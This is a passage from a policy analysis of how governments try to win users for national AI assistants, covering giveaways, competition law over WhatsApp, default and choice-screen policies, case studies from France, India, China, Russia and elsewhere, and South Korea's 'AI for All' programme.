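Google and OpenAI followed within months. Google worked with the operator Jio to offer 18 months of its AI Pro plan, which Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, values at ₹35,100. By October 2026, the offer was limited to people over 18 on an unlimited 5G plan costing at least ₹349, according to Pratahkal (2026), a Hindi-language news site. OpenAI made its offer without an operator. From 4 November 2025, it gave a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, to users in India who signed up, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported.

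The giveaways are ending. Airtel's closed to new customers in January 2026. Jio had stopped accepting new users by 16 November, though the first people to join have free access until about spring 2027 (Chouhan, 2026, *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*). The first free years of ChatGPT Go ran out in November, and the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels (Business Today, 2026, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*). It is too early to know how many will keep paying.

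Perplexity's results are the only ones so far. Sacra reports that Perplexity's revenue from Indian subscribers was roughly 60 percent higher between February and mid-August 2026 than while the offer was open. Sacra can't separate people who decided to pay from people whose subscriptions renewed automatically, so some of the new revenue may come from the same inattention that kept people on Bing.

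Perplexity's deals with Motorola, Airtel and more than two dozen other operators did little for its position. In early 2026 it wasn't among the three assistants that took most of the time people spent in such apps. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the digital policy publication MediaNama, told reporters in an article on Scroll that Perplexity was neither a household name like ChatGPT nor distributed like Meta AI on WhatsApp. Most national assistants would also lack a well-known name and that kind of distribution.

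A government could ask operators to bundle a domestic assistant, or pay them to. India has already restricted what operators can give away. In 2016 its telecoms regulator ended Free Basics, Facebook's package of free but limited internet access, in India by barring operators from charging different prices for different content. But operators prefer products their customers already want. Even SK Telecom, which leads the development of A.X K1, one of South Korea's national models, has partnered with Perplexity.

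### The fight over WhatsApp

A messaging app is an attractive way to reach people because they open it many times a day and can talk to an assistant there as they would to a friend, without installing anything. The app's owner decides which assistants may use it. Outside a few countries with strong messaging apps of their own, that owner is often Meta, which owns WhatsApp.

AI companies offered their assistants through WhatsApp's business tools until 2025, when Meta changed the terms to prohibit this. That left Meta AI as the only assistant on the platform. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation, and competition authorities in Italy and Brazil also examined the terms. Meta then offered to let rivals return for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said the fee was too high for them to survive.

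On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while the investigation continues (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply. The Straits Times (2026) reports that Meta had five working days to comply and that the Commission had not issued an interim order of this kind since 2019. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free.

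The Commission has since published the full decision. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored real access. The main investigation has no deadline.

Meta is complaining out of self-interest, but it is right about who benefits most. The order would let a European assistant reach WhatsApp users for free, and ChatGPT can use the same route. Competition law can keep that route open but can't reserve it for a domestic company. Winning even this much took a bloc of 27 countries, and a small country acting alone would have less leverage over Meta.

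### What a government can do short of a ban

The mildest tool is a choice screen, which asks people to pick a product when they first set up a device or browser. The EU requires one for search engines in Chrome. Allcott and colleagues used their results to predict what choice screens and stronger measures would do in the American desktop search market, where Bing's share is about 11 percent.

| Policy | Change in Bing's share | Effect on consumers, per person per year |
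|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when Chrome is first installed | +1.3 points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | +39 points | Loss of $73 |
| Bing as the default at first, choice screen later | +15 points | About zero |
| No inattention, switching costs or false beliefs about quality | +13 points | Gain of $6 |

The choice screen does little because most people pick the name they know. Research on the EU's actual screen also found small effects. In Russia, Yandex gained much more on Android phones after the competition authority made Google loosen its control over the default search engine in 2017, but Russians already knew Yandex well. A choice screen might therefore help a national assistant that is already popular, but it would do almost nothing for a new one.

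Forcing a default moves many more people, but most of them would rather use something else. If the loss per person were the same for assistants, a country with 40 million adult users would lose about $2.9 billion a year in convenience and quality. The third policy in the table is more promising because it gives people time with the unfamiliar product before they choose. A government could require new phones to open a domestic assistant for the first few weeks and then ask the owner which one to keep. It would need to be sure the assistant was good enough, since a bad first month would confirm people's doubts.

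A rule that only requires preinstallation is weaker still, because people can easily ignore an app they didn't choose. Russia has required domestic apps on new phones since 2021 and added MAX, a state-backed messenger, in September 2025. But the government had begun restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram a few weeks earlier, so MAX's growth doesn't show what preinstallation achieves on its own.

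The state could also connect a domestic assistant to public services, so that people could use it to ask about their tax return or renew a licence. The assistant's maker would pay no fees for this, though someone would have to build secure connections to old government systems. Nearly every adult would have a reason to open the assistant, which no foreign company can easily match. But most people deal with the state only a few times a year, which is far less exposure than the two weeks of use that changed minds about Bing. A jump in monthly users during tax season could therefore mean very little. A government could go further and refuse to connect foreign assistants, but that would give a worse service to citizens who prefer them.

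Procurement gives people longer exposure, because public employees would use the domestic assistant every working day. An entrant's main cost is meeting large organisations' security and support requirements, where Microsoft has an advantage because so many offices already use its software. If public employees made up a tenth of adults, all of them got a domestic assistant at work, and a third kept it for private use, the same proportion as kept Bing, the assistant would gain about 3 percent of adults. The real figure would probably be lower, because some people keep their work assistant for work only.

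Schools offer the best chance of reaching people before they form a habit. Governments or local authorities usually decide what pupils use in class, although training teachers and protecting children's data cost money. This route is slow because each year group is only about 1 percent of a typical population, so adding a tenth of the country would take a decade, and many pupils would already have ChatGPT on their phones. Governments don't always use schools to promote domestic products, and Estonia built its school programme around foreign assistants.

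### Countries with a messenger of their own

A company that runs a popular domestic messenger or portal already has people's accounts, contacts and attention, and can put an assistant in front of most of the population with a software update. Its government can offer it money, data or public contracts and has direct legal authority over it, so the country doesn't need to persuade Meta or Google to carry its assistant. The government of a country without such a company has to buy access, win it through competition law or build an audience through its own services, all of which are slow.

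But the messenger's owner is a business with its own interests. It may decide that the best way to keep its users is to offer them the assistant they already like, as South Korea's KakaoTalk did when it added ChatGPT in 2025. Even a government with a strong domestic messenger therefore has to give the owner a reason to offer the national assistant, and it is more likely to succeed if users like that assistant.

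## What became of national assistants in open and closed markets

In countries where people can freely use ChatGPT, domestic assistants have so far won small audiences. In mainland China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, several domestic assistants have tens or hundreds of millions of users. But the absence of American assistants doesn't guarantee a domestic company's success. They are also officially absent from Russia, where a Chinese assistant has taken a large part of the market, and in China some of the best-placed companies have lost to newcomers.

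### France: a growing company with a small assistant

Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral AI in Paris in 2023, and it makes Europe's best-known language models. In February 2024 it released an assistant, Le Chat, which has a free version and a Pro plan at $14.99 a month. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* puts Le Chat at a million users by mid-2024. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron urged people on television to download Le Chat instead of ChatGPT.

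Seven months later, ChatGPT still had more than fourteen times as many users in France as Le Chat. *Young People at the Forefront of the Conversational AI Revolution*, by the French audience measurement company Médiamétrie, reports that 24.5 million people, or 38.1 percent of the population, used a chatbot in September 2025. ChatGPT had 21.6 million visitors, Gemini 2.8 million and Le Chat 1.5 million, or about 6 percent of French chatbot users. Le Chat was still narrowly ahead of Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, a decent result given that its maker has no operating system or office suite to promote it.

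Loyalty to a single assistant doesn't seem to have been what held Le Chat back. In Arcep's *Baromètre du numérique* (2026), an official survey of 4,145 people in June 2025, about half of generative AI users said they used more than one tool. They could have used Le Chat as a second tool, but most people chose something else. ChatGPT led with 63 percent, followed by Gemini with 13 percent, and all the others shared the remaining 24 percent.

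More recent evidence is indirect. SE Ranking's *The European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant for search* tracks the share of website visits that come from links in Mistral's assistant, Le Chat. In France, the share rose from 0.0018 percent in 2025 to 0.0023 percent in 2026, about three times the EU share. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, credits a deal that gives Le Chat access to news from the agency AFP, and restrictions on Google's AI features in France. After a spike in January 2026, the traffic was roughly flat until May. This measure misses people who read an answer without clicking a link, but it shows no sign of a breakthrough.

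The French state has tried to spread Le Chat through the workplace. Mistral's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants and eventually make Le Chat available to all 5.7 million public employees. The first 10,000 are less than 0.2 percent of those employees, but reaching all of them would give the assistant nearly four times the audience that Médiamétrie measured.

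Mistral, the French company best able to influence how an assistant talks to the French public, was moving away from consumers. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 12 May that its customers were companies and public institutions, including the carmaker Stellantis and the bank BNP Paribas, and that its consumer business was not significant (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He also warned that AI shapes culture, language and ethics, so Europeans who import all their models will depend on choices that Americans and Chinese have made. But he said this problem did not directly concern Mistral, because it had so few consumers.

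Sixteen days later Mistral retired the name Le Chat and replaced it with Vibe. In *Vibe gets to work* (2026), Mistral presented Vibe as an agent for office work and programming and said it would soon withdraw the plain chat mode. A free version remains for quick answers. Mistral now advertises Vibe as a coding agent, and in October it pitched its trillion-parameter open-weight model, Mistral Large 4, at cybersecurity, finance and law.

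Mistral has done very well out of this strategy. Sacra dates the shift to the winter of 2024–25, when DeepSeek released open-weight models that were cheaper and better than Mistral's, and estimates that Mistral's annualised revenue grew from about $20 million to $400 million in the following year. *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, the largest funding round for a European technology company. Germany's main contender, Aleph Alpha, gave up on foundation models and turned to consulting after failing to keep up, according to *$100B sovereign AI boom* (Asplund).

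France has a thriving national AI model company that releases open weights, sells abroad and holds public contracts, but nearly nine in ten French chatbot users use ChatGPT.

### India: a national model with few large customers

The Indian government chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru company founded in 2023, to build a sovereign language model. Sarvam trained its models from scratch, and its technology covers 22 Indian languages. In February 2026 it launched an assistant called Indus, which users can type or speak to. Sarvam's *Introducing Indus* describes the app as a limited beta and says its 105-billion-parameter model is much smaller than those in the leading global assistants. Sarvam has also announced a partnership with the phone maker HMD to bring its AI to Nokia feature phones, according to BusinessGhana's *India's Sarvam launches Indus AI chat app as competition heats up*. That could reach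 people whose phones can't run the ChatGPT app.

*Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models* (Outlook Business) reports that Sarvam used a waiting list to keep demand for Indus within its domestic computing capacity. Indus therefore couldn't have matched ChatGPT's reach at once, even if everybody had wanted it. The foreign companies had no such limit. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, cites Sensor Tower's estimates for India in May 2026: 330 million monthly users for ChatGPT, 229 million for Gemini and 72.3 million for Claude. OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed just over 100 million weekly users in India around the time Indus appeared, so either most Indian ChatGPT users open it only occasionally or the monthly estimate is too high.

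Claude's growth in India matters more for a national assistant than ChatGPT's lead, because it shows that a latecomer could still grow quickly in a market where ChatGPT and Gemini had been given away for a year or more. Claude had 13.3 million monthly users there in December 2025 and more than five times as many five months later. Users spent 622 million rupees in the Claude app between April and June 2026, more than Sarvam's revenue of 451 million rupees for the whole financial year to March.

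Most of Sarvam's usage seems to come through other organisations' services. Sarvam says it handles more than two million conversations a day. Its technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and the insurer SBI Life is deploying its conversational agents across 80 million customers. People who talk to these agents probably don't know they are using Indian AI, and may still use ChatGPT for their own tasks. Maharashtra is also giving Indus to 2,500 officials, according to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* (2026).

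ThePrint's *Why aren’t Reliance, Tata, Infosys using Sarvam yet?* (2026), an opinion piece by Vasu Eda, argues that none of this is enough unless big private companies build on the model. Eda points out that India's best-known digital systems spread because participation was compulsory. Every bank had to connect to UPI, the instant-payment network, and every beneficiary had to enrol in Aadhaar, but nobody has to use Sarvam. Tata instead announced one of the world's largest deployments of ChatGPT's enterprise version, and Reliance formed a $100 million joint venture with Meta based on Llama. Eda considers both decisions reasonable for the companies, but thinks together they leave India with a capability that nobody has learned to use. If a foreign supplier then cuts off access, a model that no business has connected to its systems offers no protection.

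Eda proposes four tests of whether a company is serious: it should run Sarvam in production with real users, have a budget for this, make a named senior executive responsible for its success, and set a public deadline. These are good tests because a company can't pass them just by expressing support for sovereign AI.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Eda believes that Sarvam needs users to improve. That is plausible for an application, whose makers learn from complaints and failed requests, but use alone won't close the gap in model size and training compute. Eda also doesn't show how many companies had already adopted Sarvam, and the piece appeared in June, before the SBI Life deployment was widely known. HCLTech, one of India's largest IT companies, has since led a funding round for Sarvam, but an investor isn't necessarily a customer. Sarvam's revenue grew thirtyfold in a year but was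 only about $5 million.

Eda's argument supports putting usage ahead of ownership, but it is about usage by firms. A country could pass all four tests, with a fallback that works for banks and insurers, while its citizens kept using ChatGPT. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) finds a related problem with Latam-GPT, an open model that Chile's national AI centre coordinates for Latin America. Developers will build on it only if users switch, which they will do only if the tools are better. Several Chilean municipalities were testing it to reduce school dropout, which is one way to find a first user without having to win them over with an app.

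### Mongolia and the Gulf: too little money and plenty of it

Egune AI started with the advantage that national assistants most need, which is weak foreign competition. Its founder, Badral Sanlig, told a Taipei Times columnist that foreign chatbots handled Mongolian poorly and that the market was too small to interest their makers. Egune's first model, in 2023, wrote good Mongolian poetry but had almost no general knowledge. By 2025 the company had a 70-billion-parameter model that made things up less often and, according to Sanlig, understood the language and culture as well as a local person.

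Egune had about 20,000 daily users in September 2025, or roughly 0.6 percent of Mongolia's 3.5 million people. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, between 8 and 9 percent of the world's population. The same share of Mongolians would be about 300,000 people. Weekly counts are always larger than daily ones, but that would not account for a fifteenfold gap. Sanlig blamed a lack of resources and the difficulty of getting Nvidia chips in a country between Russia and China. Egune had business customers, including Mongolia's second-largest commercial bank, but had yet to make a profit.

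Saudi Arabia has the money that Egune lacked. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, opened Humain Chat to people in Saudi Arabia in August 2025. The assistant runs on ALLaM, an Arabic-first model with 34 billion parameters, and Humain promotes its command of Arabic dialects and knowledge of Islamic culture. The number of users is unknown, and Humain has talked far more about data centres than about users. In November 2025, within three months of the launch, it agreed with Elon Musk's xAI to build a 500-megawatt data centre and to deploy Grok, xAI's American assistant, throughout the kingdom. It later invested $3 billion in xAI.

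The United Arab Emirates went further and built its flagship project around OpenAI. Benaich (2025), in *'Sovereign AI' is political branding*, says Stargate UAE costs $20 billion and relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. Benaich, who invests in AI companies, thinks the pursuit of independence is deepening dependence. That dependence may be acceptable to a government that cares mainly about economic returns or about having computing power on its own soil. But the project doesn't produce a national assistant, and Humain's turn to Grok suggests that money alone isn't enough to produce one.

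### China: why some protected companies lost

Restrictions on both sides keep American assistants out of mainland China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their assistants there, and Chinese authorities block their websites. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have also had to follow national content rules.

Hundreds of millions of people in China have taken up AI without ChatGPT, though estimates of the number differ. CNNIC, the official internet research centre, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population, almost the same share as Médiamétrie found in France three months later. Microsoft's estimate for China that year was only about 16 percent, but Microsoft has limited data on how people use Chinese services.

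A domestic assistant's market share in a closed market is weak evidence of how good it is. If France blocked every American assistant, Le Chat would probably become one of the country's most popular, even if Mistral did not improve it. Blocking foreign assistants explains why Chinese people use Chinese ones, but not which ones they use, because all the Chinese companies have the same protection.

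Baidu fell behind in China's assistant market despite its early advantages. It has long run the country's leading search engine, and it released its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, before its large rivals. But from late 2023 it charged 59.9 yuan (about $8) a month for its best version, and made it free only in April 2025. By then ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, had built a much larger audience with a free assistant called Doubao, and DeepSeek had become famous. In September 2025 the Chinese research firm QuestMobile counted about 172 million monthly users for Doubao and 145 million for DeepSeek, with ERNIE far behind both.

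Owning a super-app, which people use for messages, payments and much else, has helped assistants less than one might expect. Tencent's WeChat has more than a billion users, yet its assistant, Yuanbao, had only about 33 million in the same QuestMobile count. Tencent had also put DeepSeek's model in Yuanbao and WeChat's search in February 2025, much as Kakao offered ChatGPT in KakaoTalk. A popular app does help, since Doubao benefited from Douyin's audience, but DeepSeek had more than four times as many users as Yuanbao without one.

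Advertising and giveaways can also get people to try an assistant. Before the Lunar New Year in 2026, Alibaba announced a 3 billion yuan campaign (more than $400 million) to promote its Qwen assistant, and Tencent promised 1 billion yuan for Yuanbao. Such campaigns reliably produce a jump in users, but many probably leave once the payments stop, as they did in Allcott and colleagues' search experiment. DeepSeek, which ran no such campaign, also lost users. QuestMobile estimated that it had about 190 million in March 2025, and the number had fallen by roughly a quarter by September.

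China's market is large enough for half a dozen rich companies to compete for the same users. The country has more than a billion internet users, so even the fourth-largest assistant can have an audience that would be a major success in most countries. This competition probably made the products better than a single protected national champion would have. The state has also encouraged demand. Eda cites a target of 70 percent adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than thirty manufacturers selling servers with DeepSeek's models installed. A small country that blocked foreign assistants would protect its own companies without getting the same competition, and might end up with no good assistant.

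Some people in China still use American assistants through virtual private networks (VPNs) or buy access from resellers. Nobody has a reliable count, partly because a VPN makes a user in China appear to be in another country to anyone measuring web traffic. Demand is easier to see among people who build AI, who will go to a lot of trouble to reach a better model. According to Asplund, Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to copy its abilities. Most other people in China have much less reason to seek out American assistants because they have several free domestic ones.

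### Russia: exclusion without a clear domestic winner

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in Russia, and Russians have had trouble paying for foreign subscriptions since Visa and Mastercard suspended operations there in 2022. These barriers should have helped the country's own assistants. Yandex, the leading search company, launched the voice assistant Alice in 2017 and later rebuilt it around its own language models. Sber, a state-controlled bank with about 100 million customers, introduced GigaChat in 2023.

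Yandex reports tens of millions of monthly users for Alice, though this includes people who ask a smart speaker to play music or read the weather forecast. But Russians could also use DeepSeek instead of Alice or GigaChat, and it was free, worked without a VPN and wrote Russian well. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 43 percent of the Russian market, which is probably too high. The same analysis gave DeepSeek 89 percent of the Chinese market, even though QuestMobile had already found more people using Doubao than DeepSeek, so Microsoft seems to miss much of the use of other domestic assistants. Even half of its Russian estimate would be a large share for a foreign company that had done little to promote itself there.

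ChatGPT also remains in use. A survey by the state pollster VTsIOM in late 2025 put ChatGPT, Yandex's model and DeepSeek fairly close together at the top, with GigaChat behind them. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so people used it through VPNs or unofficial bots in messaging apps, even though they had free domestic alternatives.

Russia and China exclude the same American companies, with very different results. Russia is a much smaller market with two main domestic developers, which have had less access to advanced chips since the 2022 sanctions. Its government also allows Chinese assistants. In Belarus, which has no comparable developer of its own, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share at 56 percent. Keeping American assistants out of a country that can't build a good one seems mainly to create a market for Chinese ones.

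### How much of DeepSeek's spread abroad lasted

DeepSeek is the only assistant from outside the United States that has won a large audience in other countries. It had none of the advantages that put Gemini on people's phones, and it spent almost nothing on advertising. In January 2025 it offered a free reasoning model that showed its step-by-step working, while OpenAI reserved its best reasoning models for paying customers. The news that a little-known Chinese company had built such a model cheaply made it famous within days.

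Part of the advantage disappeared almost as quickly. On 31 January OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users access to a reasoning model for the first time. Chinese assistants' share of web visits fell from the 13 percent Wang and Siler-Evans found in February to just under 7 percent in August. Visits fell less sharply, from a peak of 763 million a month to about 560 million, because the market had grown.

By October 2026 DeepSeek had between 3 and 4 percent of visits to the seven largest chatbots in Momentic's series, or more than 300 million visits a month if ChatGPT's traffic was within its recent range. The earlier figures cover thirteen Chinese assistants and the later one only DeepSeek, so its exact loss is unclear. Well over half of the peak share has probably gone, but a large audience remains. DeepSeek's place among the three assistant apps on which people spent the most time in early 2026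 also suggests a large audience, although that ranking includes its Chinese users.

DeepSeek's remaining use is concentrated in countries where American assistants are unavailable or expensive. Microsoft found high shares in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, and lower ones in several African countries. Elsewhere, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek blocked in January 2025, South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and several governments banned it from official devices.

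Counting visits to DeepSeek's own assistant also misses influence that lasts after users leave. Because the model's weights are open, Tencent could put it inside WeChat and American companies could run it on their own servers. This was a success for China's AI industry, but DeepSeek had no direct relationship with those companies' customers, couldn't show them anything else and earned nothing from their questions. A country that releases a good open model may get a large foreign audience for it without attracting foreign users to its own assistant.

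### Why some countries kept their own search engines

Search engines have a longer history than AI assistants. Google came to dominate search nearly everywhere, but Yandex in Russia, Naver in South Korea and Seznam in the Czech Republic stayed ahead of it for years. Seznam opened in 1996 and the other two before the end of the decade, when Google was new or not yet in their markets. None of them began as a late, state-funded response to Google.

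They also did some things that Google at first did badly. Yandex built its search around Russian grammar, in which one word can take a dozen endings. Naver had too few Korean web pages to search, so in 2002 it opened a service where people answered one another's questions, and it kept those pages out of Google's results. All three became portals with news, email or maps, which gave people a reason to visit every day. Advertising paid for the improvements.

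Seznam lost first place to Google in the 2010s, when Czechs began to search on phones. It has blamed Google's Android licensing terms for phone makers and has demanded compensation. Yandex might also have lost its lead to Google if the Russian competition authority hadn't intervened.

Qwant, which launched in France in 2013, had political support that the others lacked. The French government made it the default on civil servants' computers, and the European Parliament has now replaced Google with it, according to SE Ranking. But Qwant arrived long after Google had come to dominate French search, and for much of its life it bought many of its results from Microsoft, a practice Benaich calls "wrapping Microsoft Bing". People who tried it found something like Bing with better privacy, and its share of French searches has stayed at around 1 percent. A national assistant that wraps a foreign model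 could disappoint its users in the same way, unless what it adds to the model is useful.

### Do the same conditions explain the AI cases?

The three successful search engines started early, did something visibly better for local users, had their own way of reaching those users, and earned enough to keep improving. The AI assistants can be judged by the same conditions.

| Assistant | Early in its market? | Advantage people notice? | Own route to users? | Money to keep improving it? | Result |
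|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, France | No | Little, since ChatGPT writes good French | No | Yes, mostly from businesses | 1.5 million monthly users, then a turn to work and coding |
| Indus, India | No | Possibly, in speech and smaller languages | No | Limited by chips | Beta with a waiting list |
| Egune, Mongolia | Fairly | Yes, in Mongolian | No | No | 20,000 daily users |
| Humain Chat, Saudi Arabia | No | Possibly, in Arabic dialects | No | Yes, from the state | Audience unknown; maker also promotes Grok |
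| Alice, Russia | Yes, as a voice assistant | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes, though chips are scarce | Large, alongside DeepSeek and ChatGPT |
| Doubao, China | Yes, thanks to exclusion | Some | Yes | Yes | 172 million monthly users |
| ERNIE, China | Yes, thanks to exclusion | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | Far behind its rivals |
| DeepSeek, outside China | No | Yes, for some months | No | Yes | 3–4% of web visits to large assistants |

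No national assistant in an open market met all four conditions, and none gained a large domestic audience. That fits the search record, but seven countries and a list drawn up after the fact can't prove that the conditions explain the outcome. ERNIE is the most useful test of the list because it met every condition at the start and still lost, so the four together aren't enough. Baidu charged for its best model while others gave theirs away, and its early lead in quality didn't last.

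DeepSeek is an exception in the other direction, since it spread abroad without an early start or its own route to users. An advantage that people notice therefore seems to matter most, and how long users stay depends on how long that advantage lasts. DeepSeek's free reasoning model impressed many people in January 2025, but OpenAI could match it in days. A decade of answers from Korean users, or a secure connection to a country's tax office, is harder for a rival to copy.

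A new national assistant can no longer get an early start, except among people who don't use an assistant yet. Blocking foreign assistants would recreate that advantage, but it would also take away services that people already rely on. China succeeded with this approach, but it started before its population had got used to ChatGPT. In France, a ban today would remove the main assistant of millions of people, and many would presumably keep using it through a VPN, as Russians do.

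## South Korea's attempt to give every citizen a domestic assistant

South Korea is trying to win a mass audience for domestic assistants while leaving foreign ones open to everyone. On 15 December 2026, three groups of companies plan to launch free assistants for the whole population under a shared brand, "AI for All". The state pays for chips and requires the companies to rely mainly on Korean models. The services had not launched by 5 December, but the rules, targets and budget are public, as are figures for the assistants Koreans use now. That is enough to judge the plan and describe what success would look like.

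### What Koreans use now

In October 2026, ChatGPT's phone app had 18.76 million monthly users in South Korea, more than a third of the country's 51 million people. *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reported these figures from the analytics service Mobile Index.

| Phone app | Monthly users, October 2026 | Change in a year | Minutes per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.76 million | +43.8% | 163 |
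| Claude | 2.1 million | about 15 times as many | 111 |
| A. (SK Telecom) | 1.07 million | −42.5% | — |
| Perplexity | 0.57 million | −30.9% | — |

The counts leave out people who use an assistant in a web browser. They also miss much of Gemini's use, because people can reach it through the Google app. Claude's second place therefore holds only among the apps that Mobile Index can count properly.

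The decline of A. should worry the planners of AI for All. SK Telecom is the country's largest mobile operator and can promote its assistant to millions of subscribers, yet A. lost more than two-fifths of its users in a year. ChatGPT gained 5.7 million users over the same period, more than five times as many as A. had left. Perplexity, SK Telecom's foreign partner, also lost users. Claude's growth shows that Koreans were willing to take up another assistant, but few of them chose the domestic one.

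The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs AI for All, relies on a 2025 survey that found about 23 million users of generative AI. The ministry says 21 million of them use the free versions of foreign assistants. It also says about a third of Koreans don't use AI, but 23 million is less than half the population of 51 million, so the two figures must be based on different definitions or age groups.

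Most people the government hopes to attract therefore already have a free assistant. The new services can offer them unlimited use, which the free foreign versions don't.

### From a national model to a national service

AI for All builds on an earlier policy to develop a Korean model that can compete with the world's best. Since 2025 the ministry has supported Korean teams that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, and has dropped some teams after evaluations. One result is SK Telecom's A.X K2, the 688-billion-parameter successor to the A.X K1.

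That project produces models but no users. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced the second half of the policy on 13 July. 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*, quotes Bae's hope that everyone will learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic. The ministry would create demand for Korean models by paying companies to turn them into a service for the whole country.

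Six consortia applied by August, and on the 28th the ministry chose the three led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT. Han (2026), in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of "AI for Everyone"*, describes a two-stage contest. A written round checked each bidder's models, infrastructure and plans for using the chips, and a presentation with a prototype video then decided the winners. Of the 100 points in the second round, 50 were for accessibility and winning users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for helping the domestic AI industry, according to 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*. The ministry had just spent a year picking the best models, but here it gave half the marks for reach. Given what happened to A., that priority seems right, though it favoured two phone companies and the owner of the national messenger.

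A ministry official set out the main rules at a briefing in July, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. Each company must offer a general chatbot and a public-service agent, meaning software that finds benefits, checks whether the user qualifies and applies for them. The basic functions of both must be free and have no usage cap. Companies may charge for specialised or advanced features, or show adverts in them. They can't just add a few functions to an existing platform, because the ministry wants a distinct AI for All service.

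The rules on models are stricter. At least 50 percent of use must go to Korean models that meet the foundation-model project's standard of independence, which broadly means that someone in Korea trained them from scratch. At least 30 percent must go to Korean models made by other companies. These quotas can overlap, so a company with no model of its own could meet both by using only other firms' models. Foreign models are allowed only for tasks that Korean ones struggle with, such as very hard reasoning or work with images, and the state won't pay for the use of foreign models (장, 2026, *"해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은*).

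How the ministry measures these shares could matter as much as the percentages. In July it was considering counting output tokens. Hard questions tend to produce long answers, so a few of them can use up the allowance for foreign models. If a service sent one in ten questions to a foreign reasoning model, and those answers were five times as long as the others, the foreign model would produce 36 percent of all output.

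SK Telecom's head of AI described the split to reporters as 50-30-20, with no single model supplying more than half. That seems to leave 20 percent for foreign models, a limit the example would break. But a KT executive said at the same event that the company would not fix ratios artificially at the expense of performance, so the quotas may prove looser in practice. Han and Shin (2026) report both remarks in *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service*.

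In return, the three consortia share 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year to build and launch their services. The government has budgeted 250 billion won for 2027, or about $175 million at 2025 exchange rates. About 170 billion would go to leasing roughly 2,000 B200s, 30 billion would be split equally among the consortia, and 50 billion would pay for more agents.

### Telephone, portal and messenger

The three services share a brand but will probably require separate sign-ups. Their names and how they reach users are from 김 (2026), *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*, and their targets are from Money Today's *'AI Blueprint for All' SKT, Kakao, KT Aim to Secure 5 Million*.

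| Lead company | Service | Main route | Main Korean models | Monthly users by end of 2026 | Later target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Adot All (에이닷올) | Phone calls and text messages | A.X K2, with Upstage, Motif and LG models | 5 million | 10 million by October 2027 |
| Kakao | Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사) | KakaoTalk | Kanana, LG's EXAONE | 5 million | 10 million by February 2027, 30 million by 2030 |
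| KT | Ieum Cube (이음큐브) | Daum portal, partner sites, television | Mi:dm, with Upstage and Motif models | About 5 million | Systems ready for 20 million in 2027 |

SK Telecom has the most original approach. People will be able to call or text a number to talk to the assistant without installing anything, which should suit older people who avoid apps. The company is also developing an assistant that makes calls for its user. *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026) describes an October demonstration in which the AI calls a restaurant from the user's own number and introduces itself as that person's AI agent. It can then ask about a table, parking or whether a dog is welcome, even if the restaurant has never joined a booking site. The function was still in development in October, and questions about identity checks, security and payment were unresolved.

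KT wants to put its assistant inside services people already use. Someone comparing air conditioners on the price-comparison site Danawa, for example, could ask about running costs on the same page. KT's partners also include the fashion retailer Musinsa and the property app Zigbang. Together the partners claim more than 60 million users, which exceeds South Korea's population, so the total counts many people more than once. The weak point is Daum, a portal that has long trailed Naver by a wide margin.

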